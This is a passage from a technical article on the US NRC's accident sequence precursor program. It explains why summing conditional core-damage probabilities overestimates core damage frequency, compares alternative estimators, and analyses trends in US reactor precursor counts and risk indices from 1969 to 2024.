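WASH-1400 had also omitted some accidents or counted them as negligible. Bernero told the commissioners that the light bulb at Rancho Seco "wasn't even in the book". The Three Mile Island sequence appeared in a footnote, but it added almost nothing to the total because the pressurized water reactor that Rasmussen's team had modeled was a Westinghouse plant, whose relief valve rarely opens. Their figure may have been roughly right for that plant, and the Oak Ridge study gives little reason to think otherwise, but it does give good reason to doubt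 that two plants could represent the whole industry.

Modeling every plant separately would have solved only part of the problem. In May 1979 the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey lost its feedwater in an event that Oak Ridge scored at 0.016. Basin and colleagues noted that the plant's own unpublished risk assessment did not include the sequence.

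## Statistical problems in adding precursor probabilities

Much of the dispute over the 1982 Oak Ridge estimate concerned individual scores, such as the one for the Browns Ferry fire. But even if every score had been right, the total would have been a biased estimate of core damage frequency (CDF), because adding the scores counts some failures more than once. The Oak Ridge team acknowledged this in its next report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1980–1981*, by Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984). Their formula was

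estimated CDF = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / T

Each P is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of one precursor, and T is the number of reactor-years. The earlier sum included only precursors that began with an initiating event. Later sums have also included the ΔCDPs of degraded conditions, which adds a second source of overcounting.

### How one failure becomes two

*An interpretation of accident precursor data* (1993), an NRC conference paper, sets out the rule that observed successes earn no credit. The rule is sensible for a single event but causes problems when analysts add up the precursor probabilities.

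Cottrell and colleagues showed this with a plant that has one safety function. Suppose that N upsets occur and the function fails in i of them, so there are i accidents. The estimated failure probability is i/N. Each of the i failures scores 1, and each of the other N − i events scores i/N, so the total is

i × 1 + (N − i) × (i/N) ≈ 2i

With 5 failures in 100 upsets, the scores add up to 5 + 95 × 0.05, or 9.75, although only 5 accidents happened. The number of observed failures and the number the model expects in the same upsets are both good estimates of the number of accidents. The formula adds these estimates when it should average them.

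The imaginary plant with two diesel trains, whose true CDF is 0.1 × 0.01², or 10⁻⁵ per year, shows how the error grows. Analysts who score every loss of power at this plant will get one of three results:

| Outcome of a loss of power | Chance | CCDP | Average contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains work | 0.9801 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One train fails | 0.0198 | 10⁻² | 1.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
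| Both trains fail | 0.0001 | 1 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1 | | 3.96 × 10⁻⁵ |

The accidents in the third row already add up to the correct figure, so including everything above them makes the total about four times too high.

The same result follows from looking at one train at a time. A train contributes a factor of 1 to the score when it fails and 0.01 when it works, so its average factor is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, almost twice its true failure probability. With two independent trains, the average score is 0.0199², and the expected yearly total is 0.1 × 0.0199² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵. With three, the total would be nearly eight times too high. Better data will not remove the doubling, because it occurs even if analysts know the failure probability exactly.

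### Adding the outages

Degraded conditions make the overcount worse. Suppose that each train's 1 in 100 chance of failure arises because it is broken for 1 percent of the time, about three and a half days a year. While one train is out, the plant's CDF is 10⁻³ per year instead of 10⁻⁵. If analysts find and score every outage, the yearly ΔCDP for one train is

(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁵) × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The two trains together add about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which raises the precursor sum to 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the true CDF. The added risk is counted twice, because the ordinary failure probability of 1 in 100 already includes the time the trains spend broken.

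The factor of six assumes that analysts score each outage separately, with the other train at its ordinary probability of failure. If the outages are independent, both trains will be down together 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. During those minutes any loss of grid power damages the core, so the CDF is 0.1 per year and the overlap adds another 10⁻⁵ to the sum. Analysts who catch the overlaps, as the NRC tries to do, will get a sum about seven times too high. At this plant, catching them makes each score more accurate but makes the sum a worse estimate of CDF.

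If the outages were additional to the 1 in 100 failures on demand, each train would be unavailable on about 2 demands in 100 and the true CDF would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The overcount would therefore be smaller than it appears in a model that omits the outages.

### When the doubling disappears

Cottrell and colleagues also found a case in which the sum hardly overcounts. Analysts estimate most failure probabilities from routine tests, which far outnumber real emergencies. Suppose a function fails in 5 of 100 real upsets but in only 10 of 10,000 tests. The pooled failure probability is 15/10,100, or about 0.0015. The scores then add up to 5 + 95 × 0.0015 ≈ 5.1, close to the 5 failures that occurred.

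Failures are much more common in real upsets here because something links them to the upset. A storm might cut off the grid and also block the diesel generators' cooling water, or the same badly trained crew might have maintained both systems. The sum comes out nearly right because the model badly underestimates the chance of failure. If analysts discovered the link and raised the failure probability to 0.05, the total would go back to 9.75.

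Cottrell and colleagues concluded that the effective number of failures per function was between one and two times the actual number, depending on how strongly the events were linked. They said that their procedure gave a biased estimate and that work on an unbiased one was under way.

Cottrell's team named a second, smaller source of overestimation. If a pump breaks at a random moment between monthly tests, it is always broken at the next test, but on average it has been broken for only half the month. A failure probability taken from tests can therefore be twice the chance of finding the pump broken on a random day. The team expected the real error to be less than a factor of two because their estimates left out other periods when equipment was unavailable.

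### What the sum leaves out

Other errors lower the sum, including one caused by the program's threshold. At the imaginary plant, a single broken train reaches a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁶ after about nine hours, so shorter outages add nothing to the sum. At a plant with more backup equipment, analysts may exclude outages lasting days or weeks. The rule that excludes ordinary reactor trips similarly leaves out initiating events. Trips in which everything works have low scores, but they happen far more often than losses of grid power.

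Unreported faults are also missing. For the 1980–1981 events, Cottrell and colleagues reread a random tenth of the 1981 reports and found no precursor that the first reading had missed. From this they estimated that they had caught at least 81 percent of the precursors in the file, and they did not correct for any they missed. Rereading reports cannot detect events that plants never reported.

Some dangerous conditions were on file but had no probability assigned to them. In May 1980, the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska found that leaking reactor coolant had corroded several of the steel studs that held a coolant pump together. Further damage might have opened a large break. The analysts left the event out because no break had occurred and they had no way to estimate how likely one had been. Twenty-two years later, the NRC needed burst tests and simulations to make a similar estimate for Davis-Besse.

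The 1984 method also missed combinations of failures in different systems. Suppose a plant has two functions, A and B, each with two trains, and A's first train can work only with B's first and A's second only with B's second. The plant is in trouble if it loses both A trains, both B trains, A's first and B's second, or A's second and B's first. The analysts' failure probabilities covered only the first two of these four combinations. If all the trains are equally reliable and fail independently, the estimate is half of what it should be.

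The sum usually leaves out accident paths that start with a rare upset. Suppose that a large earthquake strikes the imaginary plant once in 10,000 years and has a 10 percent chance of leading to core damage. It would add 10⁻⁵ to the plant's CDF, as much as all the losses of grid power. But the 1982 estimate covered 432 reactor-years, and the chance of such an earthquake in that time is only about 4 percent. Most likely, the earthquake would not occur and would add nothing to the sum. If it did occur, its score of 0.1 would add 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, 23 times its true contribution. The sum would be right on average over many histories but too low in most of them.

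Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, proved that the sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the rate of core damage. This is true of the accident paths that analysts observe and score. The published totals need not be too high, however, because they also depend on what the analysts missed, and there is no reason why the overcounting and the omissions should cancel.

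### A few large scores

A precursor sum is much less certain than the number of precursors behind it would suggest. At the imaginary plant, 432 reactor-years should bring about 43 losses of power. Because train failures are rare, the precursor sum for the losses of power depends almost entirely on whether there were none, one or two of them:

| Single-train failures in 43 losses of power | Chance | Precursor sum per reactor-year |
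|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One | 37% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two | 16% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The most likely sum equals the true value, but the average sum is four times too high. In about 1 history in 230, both trains fail together at least once, and the sum is then more than 2.3 × 10⁻³, over 200 times the true value.

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, model the uncertainty in the total by treating the number of precursors as a Poisson variable, meaning that events occur independently at a constant average rate, and each score as an independent random draw. The variance of the total then equals the expected number of precursors multiplied by the average squared score, so the largest scores have a disproportionate effect. At the imaginary plant, the standard deviation of the sum is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, four times the sum's average,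 and about 98 percent of the variance comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance that both trains fail.

The constant rate is a simplification. Basin and colleagues pointed out in their review of the 1982 study that mechanical equipment tends to fail more often when it is new or worn out. The Oak Ridge analysts had tested the assumption of a constant rate and found no conclusive evidence for or against it.

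Real data have the same lopsided pattern. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the historical CDF of American reactors from about 4,300 reactor-years. Three Mile Island contributed 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, almost as much as all the other precursors together (2.5 × 10⁻⁴). They thought that scoring the accident as 1 overcounted it, because the relief valve could have closed and the same circumstances would not have led to core damage every time.

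Scoring each core-damage accident as 1 and dividing the total by reactor-years gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of core-damage frequency. Adding near misses to that total biases the estimate. An analyst who wants to use near misses should decide in advance where observation stops and the model takes over, for example at the loss of feedwater, and score accidents and near misses the same way from that point.

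Years without an accident are less extreme, but a minority of events still decides the total. Sattison gives the number of precursors in each tenfold band of scores for 1990 to 1993. If each precursor is placed at the midpoint of its band on a logarithmic scale, the shares are:

| Score | Precursors, 1990–1993 | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 | 23% |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30 | 69% |
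| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 33 | 8% |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 35 | 1% |

The 35 precursors in the bottom band, more than a third of the list, hardly affect the result, so lowering the threshold below 10⁻⁶ would not have changed the total much unless a great many events lay just under it. But one analyst's decision about a single event can change the estimate by a fifth.

### Testing a risk model with a risk model

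In October 1983 the NRC set and ranked three objectives for the precursor program. The third was to estimate the frequency of severe core damage as an alternative source of data for testing the results of probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). That test requires an estimate that does not depend on PRAs, but a precursor score is only partly independent because part of it comes from a risk model.

Suppose the imaginary plant has an undiscovered flaw that causes 5 percent of train failures to disable both trains at once. The true CDF is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵, six times the plant's PRA estimate. Analysts will still score every event as before. If no accident happens, what could they learn from the precursors?

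| | No hidden flaw | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CDF according to the PRA | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| True CDF | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average precursor sum, leaving out accidents | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The near misses look the same in both cases, though their scores add up to slightly less at the more dangerous plant because some of its single failures have become double ones. Apart from tests, only a failure of both trains during a loss of power would reveal the flaw. At this plant that is an accident, with an expected wait of about 17,000 reactor-years. Tests could reveal the flaw much sooner if they found both trains broken at once. This is a good reason to include degraded conditions in a precursor program, even though adding their scores inflates the sum.

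Near misses can test the part of a model that covers the failures that happened. They can show that upsets are more frequent than the model assumes, that two systems fail together more often, or that a whole accident path is missing. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that the agency's models did not capture 30 percent of the American precursors between 2000 and 2010. This finding does not depend on the precursor scores, and it is probably the best evidence against probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) that the program has produced.

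The early Oak Ridge work was less circular than modern practice in one respect. Its failure probabilities came mostly from the event reports, so they could contradict WASH-1400, as they did on auxiliary feedwater. Today's scores come from the NRC's detailed plant models, which share much of their structure and data with the licensees' own PRAs. These scores are more accurate for each plant, but their sum is a weaker test of the PRAs.

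*Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a calculated CDF is biased toward optimism because the calculation cannot account for how safety equipment depends on the upsets it must respond to, and that the bias cannot be corrected because the propensity for core damage cannot be observed directly. The first claim is plausible for events like the Duane Arnold storm, which cut off the grid and clogged a generator's cooling water supply. A PRA can include such links when analysts think of them, as the Duane Arnold analysis did, so the bias depends on how many they miss. The second claim is too strong for a whole fleet, which has had one accident and many partial failures, but close to the truth for any single plant.

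These biases make agreement between a precursor sum and a PRA hard to interpret. Overcounting raises the sum, while a failure probability that both models set too low reduces both figures, so the two can match even if both are wrong.

### Counting each failure once

Several researchers worked on better estimators. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, a 1996 review of the methods, covers a 1985 NRC paper by D. Rubenstein, "Core Damage Overestimation". Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens published an approach in 1990, after a Technical University of Delft study of whether chemical plants could use precursor analysis. Vicki Bier published a paper in 1993 on statistical methods for estimating rare events from precursors, and Lee Abramson presented another estimator at a 1994 conference.

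Any correction must specify which failures are observed and which are modeled, and use each only once. The versions below are simplified for the imaginary plant and are not the published formulas. N is the number of losses of power, M the number of train failures during them, K the number of accidents, T the reactor-years and p the chance that a train fails.

- Observe only the losses of power: (N/T) × p². This is an ordinary PRA with a measured upset frequency. It is very stable, with an error of about 15 percent from chance in 432 reactor-years. It relies completely on the model for both train failures, including the assumption that they are independent.
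- Observe the first failure as well: (M/2T) × P(the other train fails, given the first). The division by two is there because either train could be the first to fail. An unexpectedly high failure rate now raises the estimate, but the result is noisy, because 432 reactor-years bring less than one train failure on average.
- Observe everything: K/T. No model is needed, but the answer is almost always zero.

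All three have the same average, 10⁻⁵, if the model is right. The precursor sum in effect adds them, counting the middle one twice, once for each train. Dividing the sum by four would therefore remove the bias at this plant. Minarick's division by 3 in 1982 was a similar correction, and about the right size for events in which one or two further failures would have led to core damage. No single divisor works for a real list of precursors, because plants have different numbers of safety systems and some events begin with several of them already lost.

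Near misses add no information when every step is estimated from the same operating record, without a model. The frequency of upsets is N/T, the fraction in which train A fails is M_A/N, and the fraction of those in which train B also fails is K/M_A. Their product is K/T, so the near-miss counts cancel. Near misses improve on counting accidents only if the analyst brings in something from outside, such as test results or an assumption that failures in different events have the same probability. Choosing an estimator therefore mainly means deciding how much to trust the model, and a statistical formula cannot settle that.

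### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods combine a model with experience, weighting each by how much is known about it. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity such as p, and updates it with the record. Johnson and Rasmuson developed such a method for the precursor program, using both failures and successes. In this kind of calculation, a diesel generator that starts when needed lowers the estimate of p for every event.

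At the imaginary plant, suppose the prior is worth one failure in 100 demands, and the plant then has 43 losses of power with one train failure. That is one failure in 86 demands, so the updated average for p is 2/186, or about 1.1 percent. The estimated CDF is the frequency of losses of power multiplied by the average of p², which is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The other methods give these results for the same record:

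| Method | Estimated CDF per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Precursor sum | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Precursor sum divided by four | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Losses of power only | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| First failure observed | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bayesian | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Accidents only | 0 |

The Bayesian figure is higher than the true 10⁻⁵ mostly because p is uncertain. If p might be much larger than its average, both trains might be unreliable at once, and squaring p gives that possibility extra weight. This is a reasonable allowance for ignorance, but it makes the answer depend on the prior. An analyst who started with a prior equivalent to 100 failures in 10,000 demands would get almost exactly 10⁻⁵ and would learn almost nothing from the 43 events.

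Johnson and Rasmuson also proposed replacing the sum with the probability, given the record, that at least one core-damage accident would have occurred over the period. For an accident rate λ and a period of T reactor-years, this probability is 1 − e^(−λT), which is then averaged over the remaining uncertainty about λ. At the imaginary plant's true rate, the probability over 432 reactor-years is about 0.4 percent. It can never exceed 1, unlike the sum, which reached the 1.94 that puzzled the NRC's chairman in 1982.

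### Four estimators on the data for 1990 to 1993

In *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (1998), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory set out to find how large the ordinary sum's upward bias was in practice. They combined the precursors from 1990 to 1993 and calculated the average annual CDF of several classes of reactor with the sum and with the Cooke–Goossens, Bier and Abramson estimators. Because the true CDF is unknown, they could compare the estimators only with one another, and any claim about which was biased had to come from theory.

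If every precursor counted in Sattison is placed at the midpoint of its band, the scores for those four years add up to about 0.014. About 110 reactors were in service, giving some 440 reactor-years and a precursor sum of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Because the bands are wide, the exact figure could be anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Correcting for a fourfold overcount would lower the midpoint estimate to about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

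The record of no accidents in 440 reactor-years is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. The expected number of accidents over that period is 0.014 at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and 0.0035 at 8 × 10⁻⁶, so no accident was by far the most likely result at either rate.

Missing events could matter as much as the choice of estimator. In the same four years, the program's analysts set aside 168 events, more than they scored as precursors, because the events were potentially significant but impractical to analyze, some for lack of information. If these events had been as serious on average as the scored ones, including them would have made the sum 2.7 times as large and canceled much of a fourfold overcount. Their actual severity is unknown, and a formula that corrects the scored events does not account for them.

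### Proposals since 2018

Recent work has focused more on making scores comparable than on developing new estimators. Wheatley and colleagues wanted precursor analysis to answer broad questions about the risk of nuclear power, and they accepted estimates accurate to the nearest power of ten. They argued that PRAs had become too large and too different from one another for this purpose. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 21,730 basic events, the individual failures and errors at the bottom of its fault trees. They also called for a stricter definition of where the observed part of each precursor ends, so that analysts would stop counting the same risk twice.

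In *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022) built two simplified models, one for each main type of reactor, and published them for anyone to use. The model for pressurized water reactors has 249 basic events. Analysts can switch systems on or off to match a particular plant and then score events around the world with what Ayoub and colleagues call the same "ruler". The models leave out earthquakes, fires and other hazards beyond ordinary equipment failures, and cover only reactors at power.

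With a common model, two plants can no longer get different scores for the same event merely because their analysts made different assumptions. Overcounting would still occur if anyone added the scores without fixing where observation ends. Ayoub and colleagues describe precursor analysis as an alternative to PRA for estimating CDF, but they took some of their failure data from the NRC's precursor reports, so their models are not fully independent of the events they score.

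Of their changes, the treatment of shared causes helps most with the circularity problem. They used their own database of nuclear events to estimate how often a single cause, such as a poor procedure or a weak safety culture, affects several systems at once. Most PRAs leave such causes out. The estimate is rough, ranging from 0.02 to 2 percent of a system's failures, but it comes from operating experience and covers the failures that are hardest to detect from near misses at a single plant.

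## Precursor counts and total risk in US reactors since 1969

Minarick and Kukielka found 169 precursors in 432 reactor-years, or 39 per 100. In the decade to 2024, the NRC found 74 in roughly 950 reactor-years, or about 8 per 100. The 74 precursors were the lowest ten-year total in the program's history.

| Period | Precursors | Reactor-years | Precursors per 100 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
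| 1969–1979 | 169 | 432 | 39 |
| 1990–1993 | 99 | about 440 | 23 |
| 2009–2018 | 138 | about 1,000 | 14 |
| 2015–2024 | 74 | about 950 | 8 |

The reactor-years after 1979 are estimates based on fleet size, which fell from about 110 reactors in the early 1990s to 95 in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The total for 2009–2018 comes from the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019). The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026, but the figures here stop at the end of 2024 and come from the previous edition.

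The decline in the precursor rate from 1969 to 2023 is far too large to be due to chance. Its cause is harder to establish because the NRC changed how it found and scored events several times during that period.

### The most serious events

A simple count gives a fault that barely passes the threshold the same weight as one a thousand times more dangerous. The NRC therefore keeps a separate list of significant precursors, those with a score of at least 10⁻³. As of July 2024, the list had 57 events, not counting the accident at Three Mile Island.

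| Period | Significant precursors | Approximate reactor-years | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 | 432 | 11 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 900 | 75 |
| 1990–2002 | 4 | 1,400 | 350 |
| 2003–2024 | 0 | 2,200 | – |

Davis-Besse appears seven times, more than any other plant. The last eight events on the list, two of them at Davis-Besse, were:

| Date | Plant | What happened | Score |
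|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Hatch 1 | Water shorted a control panel and a relief valve stuck open while both high-pressure pumping systems were unavailable | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| June 1985 | Davis-Besse | The plant lost main feedwater, an operator's mistake cut off the auxiliary supply, and a relief valve did not close properly | 10⁻² |
| June 1986 | Catawba 1 | A weld broke and the reactor circuit leaked 130 gallons a minute | 3 × 10⁻³ |
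| December 1986 | Turkey Point 3 | The control rods failed to insert automatically and a relief valve stuck open | 10⁻³ |
| April 1991 | Shearon Harris | Broken valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the high-pressure emergency water | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| September 1994 | Wolf Creek | With the plant shut down, operators did two incompatible jobs at once and drained 9,200 gallons from the reactor circuit | 3 × 10⁻³ |
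| February 1996 | Catawba 2 | The plant lost grid power in a storm, and one diesel generator could not supply its circuits for nearly two and a half hours | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | The corroded reactor head, with faults in the sump and the pumps | 6 × 10⁻³ |

The 1985 event at Davis-Besse involved the same combination of failures as the Three Mile Island accident six years earlier. This time the operators closed a second valve behind the faulty one and restored the auxiliary feedwater by hand.

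No significant precursor has occurred since the 2002 event at Davis-Besse, which is the last entry on the July 2024 list. None of the precursors in the NRC's annual reports for 2018 and 2022 to 2024 reached 10⁻³. The NRC's criteria for abnormal occurrences, which it reports to Congress each year, cover significant precursors, and it found that no event at a commercial power plant met those criteria for fiscal year 2025.

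If the rate had been constant since 1990, the chance that all four events would fall in the first 1,400 of the 3,600 reactor-years would be about 2 percent. This slightly overstates the evidence for a decline, because the dividing line was placed just after the last event. The absence of significant precursors in the last 2,200 reactor-years also depends on the score of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the Duane Arnold storm. Most of Hunter's alternative assumptions put that event above 10⁻³. If it were counted, the rate would be one significant precursor in 2,200 reactor-years, still much lower than in any earlier period.

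### How the trend disappeared in a year

Each year the NRC tests whether the precursor rate has changed over the previous ten years. The test produces a p-value, the probability that a constant rate would give an apparent trend at least as strong as the one observed. The NRC reports a trend if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2022 Annual Report* (2023) counted 93 precursors in the ten years it covered, and the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024) counted 80. Both found a clear decline. The annual report for 2024 counted 74 and found no trend.

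| Group of precursors | p-value, 2013–2022 | p-value, 2014–2023 | p-value, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0009 (decreasing) | 0.01 (decreasing) | 0.6 |
| Initiating events | 0.0008 (decreasing) | 0.004 (decreasing) | 0.1 |
| Degraded conditions | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Losses of offsite power | 0.03 (decreasing) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Diesel generator failures | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Boiling water reactors | 0.06 | 0.02 (decreasing) | 0.05 (decreasing) |
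| Pressurized water reactors | 0.005 (decreasing) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Most of the decline in the precursor rate had happened by the middle of the 2010s, and the rate has moved up and down since then without a clear direction, so the decline did not suddenly stop in 2024. Each ten-year total differs from the one before by the year that drops out and the year that comes in, apart from small corrections. Working backward from the totals gives about 18 precursors in 2013 and 16 in 2014. The same reports list about 4 in 2018, 10 in 2022, 4 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. The decade 2014–2023 therefore began with a high year and ended with a low one, and the next ten-year total dropped the 16 precursors of 2014 and added the 10 of 2024.

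Ten years of data can reveal only large changes in the precursor rate. At about seven precursors a year, and if the events are independent, the rate would have to rise or fall by about 8 percent a year to give a p-value of 0.05, which would roughly double or halve it over the decade. The NRC found no increasing trend and concluded that plant owners' risk management was keeping risk flat or decreasing. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a rate that rose by a third.

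Testing many groups also makes a false trend more likely. The 2024 report tests nine, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false trend would be 37 percent. Only boiling water reactors showed a trend in that report, and their result was right at the limit of statistical significance.

### Sixteen diesel generator failures

The 2024 report also highlighted emergency diesel generator failures, which accounted for 16 precursors in 2022–2024, two-thirds of the total. That count equaled the program's three-year record for such failures, set in 1990–1992.

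The NRC counts an event once for each reactor it affects. One fault at each of Calvert Cliffs, Sequoyah and Susquehanna counted twice, so the 16 precursors came from 13 separate faults. Thirteen faults in three years is still a lot for a fleet of fewer than 100 reactors.

The comparison with 1990–1992 is uncertain. The fleet was larger then, so the same number of failures now means a rate about a fifth higher, but inspectors and analysts have since become more likely to catch a single broken generator. The trend test for diesel failures gave a p-value of 0.2, which neither confirms nor rules out a real increase. The faults suggest maintenance problems more than any one defect. They included debris left in a generator at Calvert Cliffs, an oil leak at Farley caused by faulty work instructions, and a failed gasket at FitzPatrick.

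### The ASP index

The NRC also publishes the ASP index, a measure of total risk. For each year, the index adds up the core-damage probabilities of the precursors that affected that year and divides the sum by the number of plants. A precursor of 10⁻⁴ therefore counts as much as a hundred of 10⁻⁶.

The index also includes a fault's risk for the whole time the fault existed, whereas a count records the fault once, however long it lasted. This matters because many faults are old when someone finds them. Of the 90 degraded conditions that became precursors in 2009–2018, 26 percent had existed for at least ten years.

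The index probably understates risk in its most recent years. If workers find a design flaw in 2030 that dates from 2015, its risk belongs to all the years in between, but today's index leaves it out. A decline in recent years could partly reflect undiscovered faults.

The index shows no trend for 2015–2024 (p = 0.7). Two of the 74 precursors make up about 65 percent of the total. Both were losses of offsite power, and they were the only precursors of the decade with scores of at least 10⁻⁴.

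The NRC's reports for 2022 to 2024 do not name the two events, but one must be the Duane Arnold storm of August 2020, which scored 8 × 10⁻⁴. The other happened between 2019 and 2021, because the 2018 report found no precursor of this size after 2012, and the 2022 report counted both events but found no new ones of this size in 2022. The most likely candidate is Waterford's loss of grid power when Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in August 2021, which fits the dates and the type of event.

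The shares also imply a rough total. The second event scored between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the two events together scored between 9 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.8 × 10⁻³. If they made up 65 percent of the total, the precursor sum for the decade was between 1.4 × 10⁻³ and 2.8 × 10⁻³, or about 1.5 to 3 per million reactor-years, compared with an estimate of about 30 per million for 1990–1993.

This figure depends heavily on one analyst's assumptions about one storm. If the Duane Arnold crew had been five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment, the event's score would have risen by 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than all 72 smaller precursors contributed together.

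### A trend in two events

Because so much of the risk comes from two events, the result of the trend test depends mostly on when they happened. If a decade's only precursor were one large event in 2020, the sixth year, a straight line fitted to the yearly totals would give a p-value of about 0.87, close to the 0.7 the NRC found. If the event happened in 2024 instead, the line would slope steeply upward, but the p-value would still be about 0.12. A single large event can never produce a significant trend by itself, but it can hide a gradual change in the smaller events.

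The index probably missed a fall in risk. The same two events made up 53 percent of the total for 2013–2022, 61 percent for 2014–2023 and 65 percent for 2015–2024. Their scores did not change, so the risk from all the other precursors must have fallen by about 40 percent between the first and last of these decades. The index showed no trend in any of the three.

A few large events also caused the earlier decline in the index, which the NRC reported in 2017 and 2018. The decade 2009–2018 contained seven precursors of at least 10⁻⁴, all in 2010–2012. Their timing would have produced a downward slope almost regardless of the smaller precursors. The slope disappeared when these seven dropped out of the ten-year window and the two losses of offsite power entered it.

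The index therefore summarizes risk better than the count does, but changes are easier to detect in the count because it has enough events to test for a trend, though most of them contribute little to the risk.

### Fewer reactors

The number of precursors per year has fallen from about 25 to 7 since the early 1990s. The shrinking fleet explains little of this decline, since the number of reactors fell by only about a seventh. Rates per reactor-year already account for the size of the fleet.

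Industry precursor rates do not account for which reactors closed. In its report for 2017, the NRC named 11 reactors with four or more precursors in the previous ten years. Three of them, Oyster Creek, Pilgrim and Duane Arnold, had at least 12 precursors in total over that decade and stopped operating between 2018 and 2020. Closing them would lower the industry's rate even if no other plant improved. This is a real reduction in risk, but it doesn't show how well the remaining plants are run.

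### Changes in rules and screening

In 1988 the NRC introduced a threshold that removed ordinary reactor trips from the list of precursors. This may have caused a drop in the count that year, but it cannot explain a decline that continued for decades afterward. The threshold removes only events with low scores, so it does not affect the list of significant precursors.

Changes in reporting rules are harder to dismiss. Lochbaum blamed looser rules for most of the roughly tenfold drop in event reports between 1981 and 2013. The number was still 300 to 400 a year in 2018, according to the NRC, but only 135 in 2022. Precursors rose from about 4 in 2018 to 10 in 2022, so most of the missing reports probably described events that would not have counted as precursors.

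Some precursors now have no event report, however. Of the 25 that the NRC listed in its reports for 2022 to 2024, seven had none, including four of the five in the 2023 report. Analysts learned of these seven because inspectors had found a performance deficiency. If a similar fault occurred without any failing by the licensee, analysts might never learn of it. The recent counts are therefore probably too low, though the evidence does not show by how much.

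The screening of reports has also changed, and some of the changes make the published decline smaller than the real one. In the 1970s and 1980s, analysts typically discarded failures that left duplicate equipment working. The NRC later found that such a failure can exceed the 10⁻⁶ threshold, and it now thinks its counts for those decades are too low.

In July 2018 the NRC and the Idaho National Laboratory revised the criteria again. They dropped losses of main feedwater that the crew could reverse, and raised the licensee risk estimate at which reports automatically go forward, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. They also reduced the chance of screening out single-train failures too early. The first two changes remove events and the third adds them. The decline began before these changes, since the NRC had already reported a falling rate for the decade to 2017.

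Inspection grades may have contributed to the decline. They supplied 62 percent of the 138 precursors in 2009–2018 (about 86) and 51 percent of the 74 in 2015–2024 (about 38). Plants may have made fewer mistakes, or inspectors may have found fewer or graded them more leniently. The counts are not enough to tell which of these happened. But the precursors the program scored itself, which do not depend on the grades, also fell by almost a third, from about 52 to 36.

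Boiling water reactors give another reason for caution. They had no precursors in 1997 and one in 1998, which the NRC (1999) attributed to their having more ways to inject water, which lowers their scores. Yet they accounted for 41 of the 90 degraded conditions in 2009–2018, although they make up only about a third of the fleet and still had their extra pumps. Aging equipment could be part of the reason, but so could the greater attention analysts now pay to the failure of a single pumping system.

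### Better plants or lower scores

The number of large precursors fell more than the number of small ones. Looser reporting and higher thresholds should have had the opposite effect, because they mostly remove minor events.

| Precursors per 100 reactor-years | 1990–1993 | 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23 | 8 |
| Score of at least 10⁻⁴ | 7 | 0.2 |

The overall precursor rate fell by a factor of three, and the rate of important precursors fell by a factor of more than 30. The steeper fall in important precursors points to a real improvement, because a plant can leave one broken pump unreported but not a loss of grid power combined with a failed generator. Precursors that began with an initiating event also fell significantly in the decades ending in 2022 and 2023, and a reactor trip is much harder to overlook than a fault in standby equipment.

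Changes in the risk models could still account for much of the fall in the large scores. Until 1992 the program used simplified calculations, which the NRC thinks may have overstated the risk of some events. Of the 31 important precursors in 1990–1993, 30 scored between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. If all the scores from those years were ten times too high, only one of the 31 would still count as important. That is about 0.2 per 100 reactor-years, which matches the latest decade. The rate for all precursors would still have been higher than today's, at about 15 per 100 reactor-years, because many of the smaller ones would have stayed above 10⁻⁶.

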